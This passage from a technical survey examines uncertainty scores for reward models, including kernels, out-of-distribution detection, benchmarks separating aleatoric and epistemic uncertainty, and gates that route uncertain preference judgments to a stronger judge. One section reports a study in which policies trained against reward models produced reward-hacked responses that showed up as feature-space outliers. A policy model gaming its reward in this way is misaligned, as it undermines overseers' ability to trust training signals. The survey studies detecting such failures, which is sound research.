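Here D is the number of new features, s² sets their scale, and W and b contain random numbers that stay fixed. The product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) is approximately s² exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is large for nearby pairs and close to zero for distant ones. The provisional margin is g = φᵀβ, with learned weights β. One further pass over the training data gives the covariance Σ of these weights, and Σ determines the uncertainty:

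Σ⁻¹ = τI + ∑ᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ,

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ).

The term φᵀΣφ is the square of the linear head's uncertainty, with φ in place of the language model's features. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) gives a version of SNGP without the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is even closer to the head in *RewardUQ*.

The final margin is g/u. With the usual choice of λ = π/8, this is the same correction that flattened the sigmoid for noisy rewards, except that the variance now comes from uncertainty about β. Dividing by u may have little effect. If s² and τ are both 1, u stays between 1 and about 1.18, so a margin of 2 falls to no less than 1.69, and the predicted preference falls from 88% to no less than 84%. Far from the data, predictions approach 50% mainly because φ has almost no overlap with the training features, which brings g itself close to zero.

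Reversing every label can also leave this score unchanged. A network with the same hidden layers and the opposite β fits the reversed labels exactly as well as the original network fit the original labels, and u is the same for every pair. Labels affect the score when training on them changes which differences the hidden layers represent. For example, if people consistently prefer accurate responses, training may produce features that separate accurate responses from inaccurate ones.

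Gillis and Trappenberg consider SNGP one of the strongest single-model methods, though it does not capture disagreement between separately trained networks. Xu and colleagues interpret u as epistemic uncertainty because wider data coverage would reduce it.

### Where a model is uncertain depends on its kernel

A kernel is a function that sets how strongly a model expects the outputs for two inputs to vary together. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, start from the standard formula for a Gaussian process's variance at a new input x:

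k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x).

X is the training inputs, k is the kernel and σ² is the noise variance. The training labels do not appear in the formula, so once the kernel and the noise are fixed, the variance depends only on the positions of the inputs.

The same input can have low uncertainty under one kernel and high uncertainty under another. Suppose there is one feature, with training points at −2 and 2 and a noise variance of 0.1. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance with the standard deviation under two kernels. The linear kernel corresponds to the linear head, and SNGP approximates the radial kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2).

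| New input | Mahalanobis distance | Linear kernel | Radial kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, in the gap between the training points | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2, at a training point | 1 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 6, beyond the data | 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

All three scores are high at 6, but only the radial kernel gives a high score in the gap. Zero uncertainty at 0 makes sense if the feature is the difference between two responses' features, because responses with identical features must have a margin of zero. But when one set of features describes the whole pair, as in the SNGP reward model, 0 is just another point in a region without data.

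D'Angelo and Henning tested several kernels on data in two clusters. The radial kernel's uncertainty followed the clusters closely. The uncertainty from the kernel of an infinitely wide network with ReLU units, a very common design, did not reflect where the data lay. Networks of ordinary width behaved much like their infinitely wide counterparts. In another test, on handwritten digits, the most uncertain digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain image of clothing. D'Angelo and Henning chose small problems to allow exact or nearly exact inference, so the failures do not come from crude approximations.

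They also argue that exact Bayesian inference need not detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model class contains only two functions, which differ everywhere. Enough training data shows which one is correct, and epistemic uncertainty then disappears for every input, including those unlike the training data.

That confidence can be justified. In another experiment, the data followed a repeating pattern. A kernel that assumed repetition had an average test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the radial kernel, although the ranges overlapped. The repeating kernel's uncertainty also stayed low far beyond the data. Generalising well requires assumptions about unfamiliar inputs, and these assumptions reduce uncertainty about them. A reward model that has correctly learned to prefer accurate answers in every subject should be confident in that preference in a new subject, even one far from the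 training data.

### Unfamiliar, from another distribution, or wrong

A gate designer might want to know whether an input is unfamiliar, whether it comes from a different distribution, or whether the judgment about it is wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that researchers have confused the first two. A feature distance measures how unusual an input's features are, but identifying the input's source requires comparing how likely the input is under each possible source.

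One of their examples uses a single number as the input. The training data has a mean of 0, the other distribution has a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An input of −3 is far from the training mean, yet it is about 3,000 times more likely under the training distribution than under the other. An input of 1 is much closer but equally likely under both. We can't tell from the distance which input is more suspect unless we know the other distribution.

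Whether the judgment is wrong is a separate matter again, as some cases from reward modelling show.

| Case | Unfamiliar features? | Different distribution? | Wrong judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare type of prompt that the reward model handles well | Yes | No | No |
| An ordinary pair in which the longer response is inaccurate, judged by length | No | No | Yes |
| A new subject in which accuracy still decides the preference, judged by accuracy | Yes | Yes | No |
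| A policy's new errors, which leave the reward model's features unchanged | No | Yes | Yes |

A distance-based gate would flag the first and third cases, where the judgments are right, and pass the two in which they are wrong.

Liu and colleagues defend caution about unfamiliar inputs with a worst-case argument. If the true preference could be anything, a prediction of 50% limits the expected logarithmic loss to 1 bit, while a prediction of 90% could lead to an expected loss of 3.3 bits. They prove that predicting 50% is safest under a broad family of loss functions. But they assume that the truth is as unfavourable as possible wherever the model has no data. The result supports lower confidence there but doesn't estimate how often the judgments are wrong.

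### Features that the network never learned

Training does not push a classifier to learn features that its task does not require. Li and colleagues trained one on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could separate photographs of dogs from the familiar classes. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The classifier could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Similarly, a reward model may not learn the details that distinguish a sound argument from one that merely resembles it, if ranking its training pairs never required them.

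Li and colleagues estimated how much information the features contain about unfamiliar inputs by training an "oracle", a linear classifier. It learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data, which a real detector would not have. They used features from four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder sets from the familiar data. Li and colleagues overstate this result when they call the remaining error irreducible, because a curved boundary might separate the features better. With a much larger vision model, the oracle's error on the hardest set was still above 5%.

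Useful features can also be present but have little effect on the score. The researchers found the main directions of variation in the familiar and unfamiliar data combined, then kept the number of directions that worked best for the Mahalanobis distance. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the choice required knowing the unfamiliar data in advance, and directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset worsened detection of the others.

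Irrelevant features can hide a clear difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose inputs have 1,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the only difference is that one feature has a mean of 0 in familiar inputs and 3 in unfamiliar ones. A distance based on that feature alone gives an AUROC of 0.97, but one based on all 1,000 gives about 0.56 because random variation in the other 999 obscures the difference.

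The paper's language experiments used confidence scores rather than distances, but they show a similar confusion between unfamiliar examples and wrong answers. BART, a language model that classified whether one sentence follows from another, was right on 96.3% of familiar examples. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, the confidence scores also accepted 95% to 96% of examples based on image captions and 83% to 88% of examples adapted from a question-answering data set. The scores therefore failed as tests for a new distribution. However, the caption data set uses the same three labels as the training data, so a model could be both confident and correct on its examples, and a gate should pass those judgments.

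More training data can make a model worse at detecting unfamiliar classes. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian output layer to fixed image features and found that detection performance fell towards that of an ordinary classifier as the training set grew. With enough data, little uncertainty about the parameters remains, even though unfamiliar classes still exist.

The linear head shows how this affects a gate. Suppose the training pairs now differ by one unit of length and, independently, by 0.1 units in their use of tables. The table gives the unweighted u for new pairs that differ by one unit in either feature.

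| Training pairs | u for one unit of length | u for one unit in tables |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags the table pair after 100 training pairs but not after 10,000, even though its difference in tables is still ten times larger than any in training. The uncertainty falls because the head is linear in tables, so the effect of a large difference can be estimated from small ones. The order of the two pairs stays the same, so a gate that flags the most uncertain pairs would be less affected than one with a fixed threshold. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance does not shrink in this way because its covariance is an average over the data.

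### When distance does track error

Distance can still be a useful guide to error under certain conditions. Let m(z) be the predicted margin for a pair with features z, and let m*(z) be the margin that matches people's preferences. Suppose that neither changes by more than K for each unit of distance. If the model's error at some training pair is e, its error at distance d from that pair is at most

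e + 2Kd.

With e = 0.2 and K = 0.5, the error is at most 0.3 at a distance of 0.1, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 5.2 at a distance of 5. Under these conditions, a short distance is good evidence that the judgment is nearly right, but a judgment at a long distance may be accurate or badly wrong.

The bound holds only if the model is accurate at the nearby training pair and the features capture what people care about. The length-only reward model fails the second condition because it gives the same features to pairs with opposite true preferences. No function m*(z) can be right for both, and the distance is zero even when the judgment is wrong.

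Liu and colleagues include a similar condition in their definition of distance awareness, which requires a "suitable" measure of distance. For sentences, they suggest similarity in meaning instead of the number of changed words. For reward judgments, a suitable measure would place pairs close together when people's preferences about them are similar. The network has to learn such a measure, so a developer cannot simply choose one. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) argues that training encourages this learning, since more meaningful distances improve a network's predictions. But training encourages only distinctions that help on the training data, so the classifier in the dog experiment could be accurate without learning to recognise dogs.

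Some results with reward models support the argument for better features. In *RewardUQ*, methods with fixed features, including the linear head, performed considerably better with a language model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than with a general-purpose one. The performance measure combined accuracy with confidence, so the improvement may not come from u alone. Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as their SNGP score rose.

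More direct evidence comes from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, who trained a reward model to discard information that does not help predict preferences. If X is the input, S the features and Y the preference, training maximises

I(S; Y) − βI(X; S | Y).

The first term favours features that predict the preference, and the second penalises any other information about the input. The researchers then trained policies against reward models and had GPT-4 mark the responses that showed common signs of reward hacking. They measured each response's Mahalanobis distance from the responses the policy gave before this training. The hacked responses were much further away, while normal responses stayed close. This pattern held across four language models and 15 data sets.

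Outliers did not reliably indicate hacking when distance was measured with an ordinary reward model's features, although the same kind of distance was informative about errors with another set of features. The result depends on GPT-4 recognising the hacks, so it does not show that subtler hacks would also be outliers.

The best distance measure also depends on the features. In Miao and colleagues' compressed features, the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily when measured by straight-line distance. Li and colleagues found the opposite with image features. Detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved as they gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions equally, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into a straight-line distance within each class.

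## Do the two estimates come apart in benchmarks?

If the aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different things, some inputs should score high on one and low on the other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this on image classifiers and found that the two estimates ranked the images in much the same order.

### Nineteen methods on two image data sets

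The benchmark covers nineteen ways of estimating uncertainty and two data sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Mucsányi and colleagues judged the aleatoric estimates using images that several people had labelled, taking the entropy of those labels as the true noise. Epistemic uncertainty has no similar true value, so as a proxy they mixed clean images with an equal number of corrupted ones and checked whether the estimated uncertainty was higher for the corrupted images. The corruption was at the second of five severity levels, which lowers accuracy on ImageNet by 27%.

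Twelve of the methods produce a distribution of predictions, so the entropy identity can split their uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. A different decomposition formula gave similar results, and corrupting the ImageNet images to add epistemic uncertainty lowered the correlations only slightly.

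On ImageNet, each estimate did well at the task meant for the other. The aleatoric estimate was almost always better than the epistemic one at detecting corrupted images, and the epistemic estimate was notably good at tracking disagreement between annotators.

Part of the correlation probably comes from the formula. Suppose two reward models' margins differ by 1 on every pair. For a close pair the margins might be −0.5 and 0.5, and for a lopsided pair 3.5 and 4.5.

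| Pair | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.96 | 0.044 |
| Lopsided | 0.14 | 0.003 |

The disagreement about the margin is the same for both pairs, but both estimates are much higher for the close pair because the sigmoid flattens out at large margins. In a data set with many close and many lopsided pairs, differences in margin size would make the two estimates rise and fall together.

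### What the correlation does to a gate

Suppose a gate flags the 10% of judgments with the highest epistemic scores. The table shows how many of them would also be in the top 10% by aleatoric score if the two scores were related like a pair of correlated normal variables.

| Rank correlation | Flagged judgments that are also in the aleatoric top 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.15 | 15% |
| 0.45 | 30% |
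| 0.78 | 56% |
| 0.93 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 91% |

A router that escalates only pairs with high epistemic uncertainty is meant to avoid sending the strong judge pairs that people disagree about. But if the epistemic and aleatoric estimates have a correlation of 0.93, three quarters of the pairs it escalates would also be among those with the highest estimated aleatoric uncertainty. The router might still catch errors, but a threshold on total uncertainty would flag mostly the same pairs. The developer also couldn't tell from the flag whether to buy a label, use a better judge or accept that people disagree.

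### Inputs that are both noisy and rare

Even perfect estimates of the two uncertainties could be correlated, because hard inputs may be both noisy and rare. Mucsányi and colleagues accept that this happens in ImageNet, where the images that annotators disagree about are also underrepresented. They put the unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less, well below the 0.78 to 0.99 they observed.

The highest rank correlation between annotator disagreement and any model's epistemic estimate is 0.45, but we doubt that this is a firm ceiling on the overlap between noise and rarity. Annotator disagreement is a noisy measure with many ties, which lowers every correlation with it. Even when the researchers picked the best available score for each method, almost all of the methods reached only 0.37 to 0.46. The true overlap could therefore be higher than 0.45, though it could also be lower, because an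 epistemic estimate that wrongly responds to noise would raise the correlation. Still, the images alone do not easily explain the gap between 0.45 and 0.99.

One pair of scores, the Mahalanobis distance and the entropy of a plain classifier's prediction, did have a low rank correlation, at 0.15. The Mahalanobis distance was also the best detector of corrupted images and had almost no correlation with annotator disagreement. But it was the only method whose developers had tuned it on a mix of clean and corrupted images, with the corruption at the same severity level as in the test. At the third severity level, ensembles did better, and at the fourth and fifth, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than the plain classifier.

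It was also poor at separating wrong predictions from right ones, which a gate that withholds judgments must do. On ImageNet, most of the other methods did this about as well as the plain classifier's own confidence, within 0.014 AUROC. Two scores can therefore be nearly uncorrelated and still help little in finding errors.

### Changing noise and data separately

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) prove in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that if the true uncertainties are correlated in a data set, valid estimates of them must be correlated too. A low correlation doesn't prove that a method has separated them, since two columns of random numbers would also have one. It also isn't enough to check that the aleatoric estimate rises with noise and the epistemic estimate rises with ignorance. Total uncertainty rises with both, so a method that reported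 it twice under different names would pass.

Their test changes one cause at a time:

- **Less data:** they train the same kind of network on between 1% and 100% of the data. The epistemic estimate should fall as data is added, and the aleatoric estimate should stay level.
- **More noise:** they keep all the inputs but shuffle the labels of between 0% and 100% of them. The aleatoric estimate should rise, and the epistemic estimate should stay roughly level.

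In each experiment, they correlate both estimates with the loss of accuracy. Ideally, an estimate's correlation is 1 when accuracy falls because of the cause it should track and 0 when accuracy falls because of the other cause. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which splits mutual information into a contribution from each class, also treats this as the correct diagnostic. The table shows the results for ensembles with the entropy split, using absolute values for the correlations that should be 0.

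| Ensemble | Epistemic, less data (ideal 1) | Epistemic, more noise (ideal 0) | Aleatoric, more noise (ideal 1) | Aleatoric, less data (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 0.97 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.73 | over 0.9 | 0.98 | over 0.9 |

On ImageNet the epistemic estimate passed and the aleatoric one failed. This is more encouraging for gates than the correlations were, since most gates rely on the epistemic estimate. The last row is less encouraging. The pretrained ensemble's epistemic estimates were very small and responded strongly to label noise, and reward models also start from pretrained networks. Pretraining may not be the whole explanation, though, because this ensemble had only three members, all fine-tuned from the same weights, while the one trained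 from scratch had ten.

The aleatoric estimate would still fail even with perfect training. The earlier example of exact updating from a uniform belief showed this for unanimous labels, and the table shows it for evenly split labels.

| Labels for the pair | True noise (bits) | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, all for A | 0 | 0.36 | 0.051 |
| 10, evenly split | 1 | 0.94 | 0.058 |
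| 100, all for A | 0 | 0.07 | 0.006 |
| 100, evenly split | 1 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

The epistemic estimate falls about eightfold with more data and hardly responds to noise. The aleatoric estimate responds to noise, but it also falls with more data when the labels are unanimous. The ImageNet ensemble showed the same pattern.

In trained networks, more data can either raise or lower the aleatoric estimate. De Jong and colleagues found that it usually rose with more data on CIFAR-10. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, it fell for most methods. In their deep ensemble, going from 10% to 100% of the data lowered the aleatoric estimate from 0.235 to 0.084 and the epistemic estimate from 0.161 to 0.037. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes on the smaller data sets to avoid underfitting, which may have made those networks overconfident.

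The test has two weaknesses for our purpose. A correlation ignores the size of a change, so an estimate that rises from 0.100 to 0.102 can score as badly as one that doubles. The test also averages over a whole data set, while a gate acts on single judgments. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that success on average doesn't guarantee success on individual inputs. A stricter test would vary noise and coverage within one data set, so that some inputs are common but disputed and others are rare but clear-cut. It would then check whether each estimate picks out the right group.

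### Regression tasks with a known answer

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, come closer to this stricter test. They took the inputs of 13 real data sets and generated numerical targets from known families of functions with known noise. They could then work out which functions remained plausible after the training sample, and define the true epistemic uncertainty at each input as

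variance of the plausible functions + (mean of the plausible functions − model's prediction)².

The second term covers the case that ensembles miss, in which all the members make the same mistake.

They ran 17 methods on 312 tasks that varied in function, noise and data coverage. The rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic part and from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric part. A version of SNGP that also learns the noise level was one of the two best methods for both parts.

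Here the two estimates were much less correlated. The true noise and the variance of the plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42. For the two estimates, it was 0.36 with a deep ensemble and 0.46 with SNGP. Some methods did far worse, including one with a correlation of 1.00. The study, which Mucsányi co-wrote, concludes that the excess correlation is milder than the 2024 benchmark suggested, at least when epistemic uncertainty is defined as variance alone.

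The study tested only regression tasks, so this success may not carry over to preferences. In regression, a network can output the noise level separately from its prediction, so the noise estimate and the ensemble members' disagreement come from separate outputs. With a yes-or-no preference label, both estimates come from the same probabilities, as in the example with the margins.

Even the methods that separated the two kinds of uncertainty were weak at finding errors. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the variance of the plausible functions more closely than it followed the full quantity, which includes the second term. The squared distance between the prediction and the true function would be the most useful quantity for a gate, but every estimate agreed with it only weakly.

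Wizgall and colleagues also tested the detection of unfamiliar data, the usual proxy for epistemic uncertainty. They trained models on white wines and checked whether the epistemic estimate was higher for red ones.

| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, wines matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| SNGP | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.97 | 0.67 |

For the second column, the researchers chose red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The wines were still distinguishable, since a classifier trained to separate them reached 0.95. The ensemble now ranked first, although SNGP tracked the true epistemic uncertainty among white wines far better. The ranking depended on which unfamiliar data the researchers chose, which also weakens the case for using a single level of image corruption in the 2024 benchmark.

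### Questions with several right answers

Tests on language models are closer to the reward-model case than tests on wine data. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) asked whether uncertainty scores still work on questions with more than one right answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

They estimated the true distribution of answers by counting how often each fact appears in English Wikipedia. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They did this for 468 questions from one data set and 2,553 from another, and called the new versions MAQA* and AmbigQA*. The true epistemic uncertainty is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated distribution and the model's own. For comparison they used TriviaQA, where each question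 has one right answer.

They estimated mutual information with ensembles of three language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They also tested semantic entropy, which samples several answers from one model, groups those with the same meaning and takes the entropy over the groups. The table gives the chance that a score correctly ranks two questions by their true epistemic uncertainty, where guessing would give 0.5.

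| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |

Small networks trained to predict epistemic uncertainty from a model's internal activations did little better, reaching at most 0.65 on MAQA*. All the scores got worse as ambiguity grew, and many of them ranked the most ambiguous questions backwards.

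The paper explains the contrast with a proof. When there is one right answer, the true distribution gives it probability 1, so a model that spreads its probability over several answers must be wrong to some degree. If its highest probability for any answer is α, its epistemic uncertainty is at least −log α. Mutual information is high only when the average prediction is spread out, so in this case high mutual information guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. When several answers are right, a spread-out prediction may match the true distribution exactly. For any prediction, there is one possible true distribution under which the epistemic uncertainty is zero and another under which it is at least log K, where K is the number of answers, and no score based on the prediction alone can distinguish the two cases.

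This matters for reward judgments because people often disagree about which response is better, so the good results on TriviaQA would be a poor guide to how a gate performs on preferences. Even on TriviaQA, where questions have one answer, the gradient-based estimate of Grünefeld and colleagues was close to chance.

But the test is stricter than a gate requires. A model that always answers "fuel" is correct every time, yet under this test it has very high epistemic uncertainty because it never says "heat" or "oxygen". The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach Wikipedia's frequencies as their training data grows. They did get similar distributions from two other text collections, and the result held when they randomly changed the distributions. We take this as strong evidence that the scores don't measure the distance to a distribution of answers,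 and weaker evidence about whether they find unacceptable answers.

### Separation with extra labels

Controlled noise can make the two kinds of uncertainty look easier to separate than they are. *ValUES* (2024), a framework for testing uncertainty in image segmentation, found that separation worked on simulated data but did not necessarily carry over to real data. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) criticises one of the *ValUES* simulations, which flips labels at random, because a simple hand-written rule could capture the resulting ambiguity perfectly. A similar objection applies to the shuffled labels in the test by de Jong and colleagues. On medical images with several annotators, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues found that the estimate theory recommends for a task usually beat the alternative, most clearly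 in ensembles, though some entanglement between the two estimates remained.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports a cleaner separation by giving each estimate its own parameters and training target. The epistemic parameters are trained to predict the model's errors, and the aleatoric parameters are trained to predict persistent ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks with information about ambiguity, this greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates without harming the predictions. The aleatoric estimate followed the recorded ambiguity, while the epistemic estimate was more sensitive to errors and to the amount of data.

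The improvement depends on the extra labels. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) applies a similar design to models that first predict human-readable concepts. The epistemic estimate tracked the model's confusion on every data set, but the aleatoric estimate tracked human disagreement only where the data recorded it. Data with one choice per pair doesn't record disagreement, so developers of a reward model trained on such data would have to collect several judgments of the same pair before they could train an aleatoric estimate this way.

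## How well do uncertainty scores find wrong reward judgments?

On fixed test sets, uncertainty scores usually find wrong reward judgments better than chance, but often only slightly better. Hardly any study compares them with the reward model's margin, which requires no extra computation. A margin close to zero already means the model gives each response a nearly equal chance of being preferred, so an epistemic score is useful only if it finds errors that the margin misses.

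### Ensembles that start from one language model

Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested ensembles of reward models on people's choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. Each member started from the same pretrained language model with a new random output layer, then trained on its own random half of the comparisons. The ensembles' averaged predictions were well calibrated, even on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data.

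To check the epistemic part against known preference probabilities, the researchers trained one reward model on all the data, treated its predictions as the true probabilities and drew new labels from them. They then trained ensembles on a subset of these labels. For each pair, they compared the variance between the members' probabilities with the ensemble's error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its prediction and the true probabilities. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with 3 members and reached 0.36 with 42.

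Suppose a gate flags the 10% of pairs with the highest variance, and variance and error are related like correlated normal variables. With 3 ensemble members, about 20% of the flagged pairs would be among the 10% with the largest errors. With 42 members, about 25% would be, compared with 10% if pairs were flagged at random.

The test favored the ensemble because the true probabilities came from a network of the same kind as its members, so misspecification could not have caused much of the error. With real preferences, the members can also share a mistake that more data would not fix.

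Gleave and Irving also used the ensembles to choose which comparisons to label. At each step, the method ranked 16 random pairs and the top one was labelled, up to 4,096 labels. Neither choosing by the variance between members nor choosing by total uncertainty was significantly better than choosing at random. They attribute this mostly to the poor uncertainty estimates, but acknowledge that random choice may be hard to beat on a task as narrow as summarisation.

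They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. If so, staying close to that model lets fine-tuning work with few labels but also keeps the members from disagreeing. They did not test this by pretraining several models, but *Helping or Herding?* (2023) later found that shared pretraining data limits the diversity of reward models.

### Counting confident mistakes

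The models in that experiment had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the largest agreed with human choices only 65% of the time. *RewardUQ* tests newer and larger models with four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to the language model's layers;
- dropout, with 20 random versions of one model;
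- the distance-based Bayesian linear head.

The researchers started with general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models built on Qwen3, with 0.6 to 8 billion. They trained these models on three preference data sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, then tested them all on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

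Each method gives a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A judgment between two responses counts as confident if their intervals do not overlap. For example, let β be 2 and the rewards be 3 and 1.5. If each uncertainty is 0.25, the intervals are 2.5 to 3.5 and 1 to 2, so the judgment is confident. If each uncertainty is 0.5, the intervals are 2 to 4 and 0.5 to 2.5, which overlap, so the judgment is not confident. A confident judgment is wrong if the response that people rejected has the higher reward.

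The paper combines these counts into a ranking score. Let T and F be the shares of right and wrong judgments, and let CT and CF be the shares that are confident and right, and confident and wrong. The score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

Without the two terms containing 0.2, this would be the share of right judgments made with confidence minus the share of wrong judgments made with confidence. Those terms raise the score for more accurate models, and they can affect it more than the quality of the uncertainty estimate does, as two hypothetical models show.

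| Reward model | Accuracy | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Difference | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always confident | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.62 |
| Less accurate, with a useful uncertainty estimate | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The always-confident model ranks higher, although a gate could do nothing with its uncertainty.

The linear head did best in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of small networks when both trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three data sets. The starting model and its size mattered most. The two methods that keep the language model frozen gained a lot from starting with a Skywork model, but they did worse than the adapters and dropout when they started from a general-purpose one. The separate counts show that the Skywork models were more accurate and also had a better balance of confident right and confident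 wrong judgments.

The ranking score improved less and less as models grew. The paper attributes this to overconfidence, since confident mistakes fell more slowly with size than confident correct judgments rose. That would fit the earlier finding that larger networks disagree less. However, the calibration plots show that even the smallest model, which mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, was slightly overconfident when its predictions were further from 50%.

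Two features of the evaluation limit what we can learn from it about gates. The counts depend on β, which the researchers set to 2 for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout but to 0.5 for the linear head. A measure that covers every threshold, such as AUROC, would avoid this choice. The paper also reports that the bounds on preference probabilities are well calibrated, but its measure penalises a bound only when the observed preference rate lies beyond it, so a method that gave every pair the interval from 0 to 1 would score perfectly.

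### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that an uncertainty score can be useful. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 preference pairs and used SNGP to score its uncertainty about each pair it judged. They sent pairs that scored above a threshold to an LLM judge, DeepSeek-R1, and compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

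| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

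The judge spent longer on the uncertain pairs, so comparing equal numbers of calls overstates the advantage of uncertainty routing. Uncertainty routing still scored higher in equal time, reaching 90.6% on RewardBench in about 540 seconds, compared with 89.1% for random routing.

The router also sometimes beat the judge. On the chat part of RewardBench, accuracy was 98.3% with 42.5% of all pairs sent to the judge, compared with 95.5% for the judge alone. The reward model must therefore have been right where the judge was wrong on at least some of the pairs the router kept.

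We can also calculate the judge's advantage over the reward model on the pairs between two thresholds by dividing the rise in accuracy from one threshold to the other by the share of pairs between them. The results are approximate because both benchmarks average accuracy over categories of different sizes.

| Pairs, from most to least uncertain | Judge's advantage on RewardBench (points) | Judge's advantage on RM-Bench (points) |
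|---|---|---|
| First 10% or so | 21 | 34 |
| Next 15% or so | 9 | 31 |
| Next 18% or so | 5 | 30 |
| The rest | 1 | 11 |

On RewardBench, the score ranked the pairs well across its whole range. On RM-Bench, it separated pairs that needed the judge from pairs that needed it less, but the order within the uncertain group hardly mattered. The pairs that the router kept on RM-Bench also included many mistakes that the judge would have corrected.

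Xu and colleagues report that accuracy falls as uncertainty rises, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench. These values are so small largely because the benchmarks have many pairs, 2,985 and 11,943 respectively. If the tests treated each pair as one observation, a rank correlation of about −0.2 would produce them. That corresponds to an AUROC for finding errors of roughly 0.68 on RewardBench and 0.64 on RM-Bench. The score is a modest detector of errors, and the router that uses it does well partly because the judge is much better than the reward model.

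### What the router's success leaves open

The score might work partly by separating subjects where the reward model is weak from those where it is strong. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 59.5% to 83.5% in mathematics and from 54.2% to 78.3% in code, but only from 91.2% to 92.7% in safety. The reward model was weak in mathematics and code generally. Sending every pair in those two subjects to the judge, and no others, would have reached about 85% accuracy, though probably with more judge calls.

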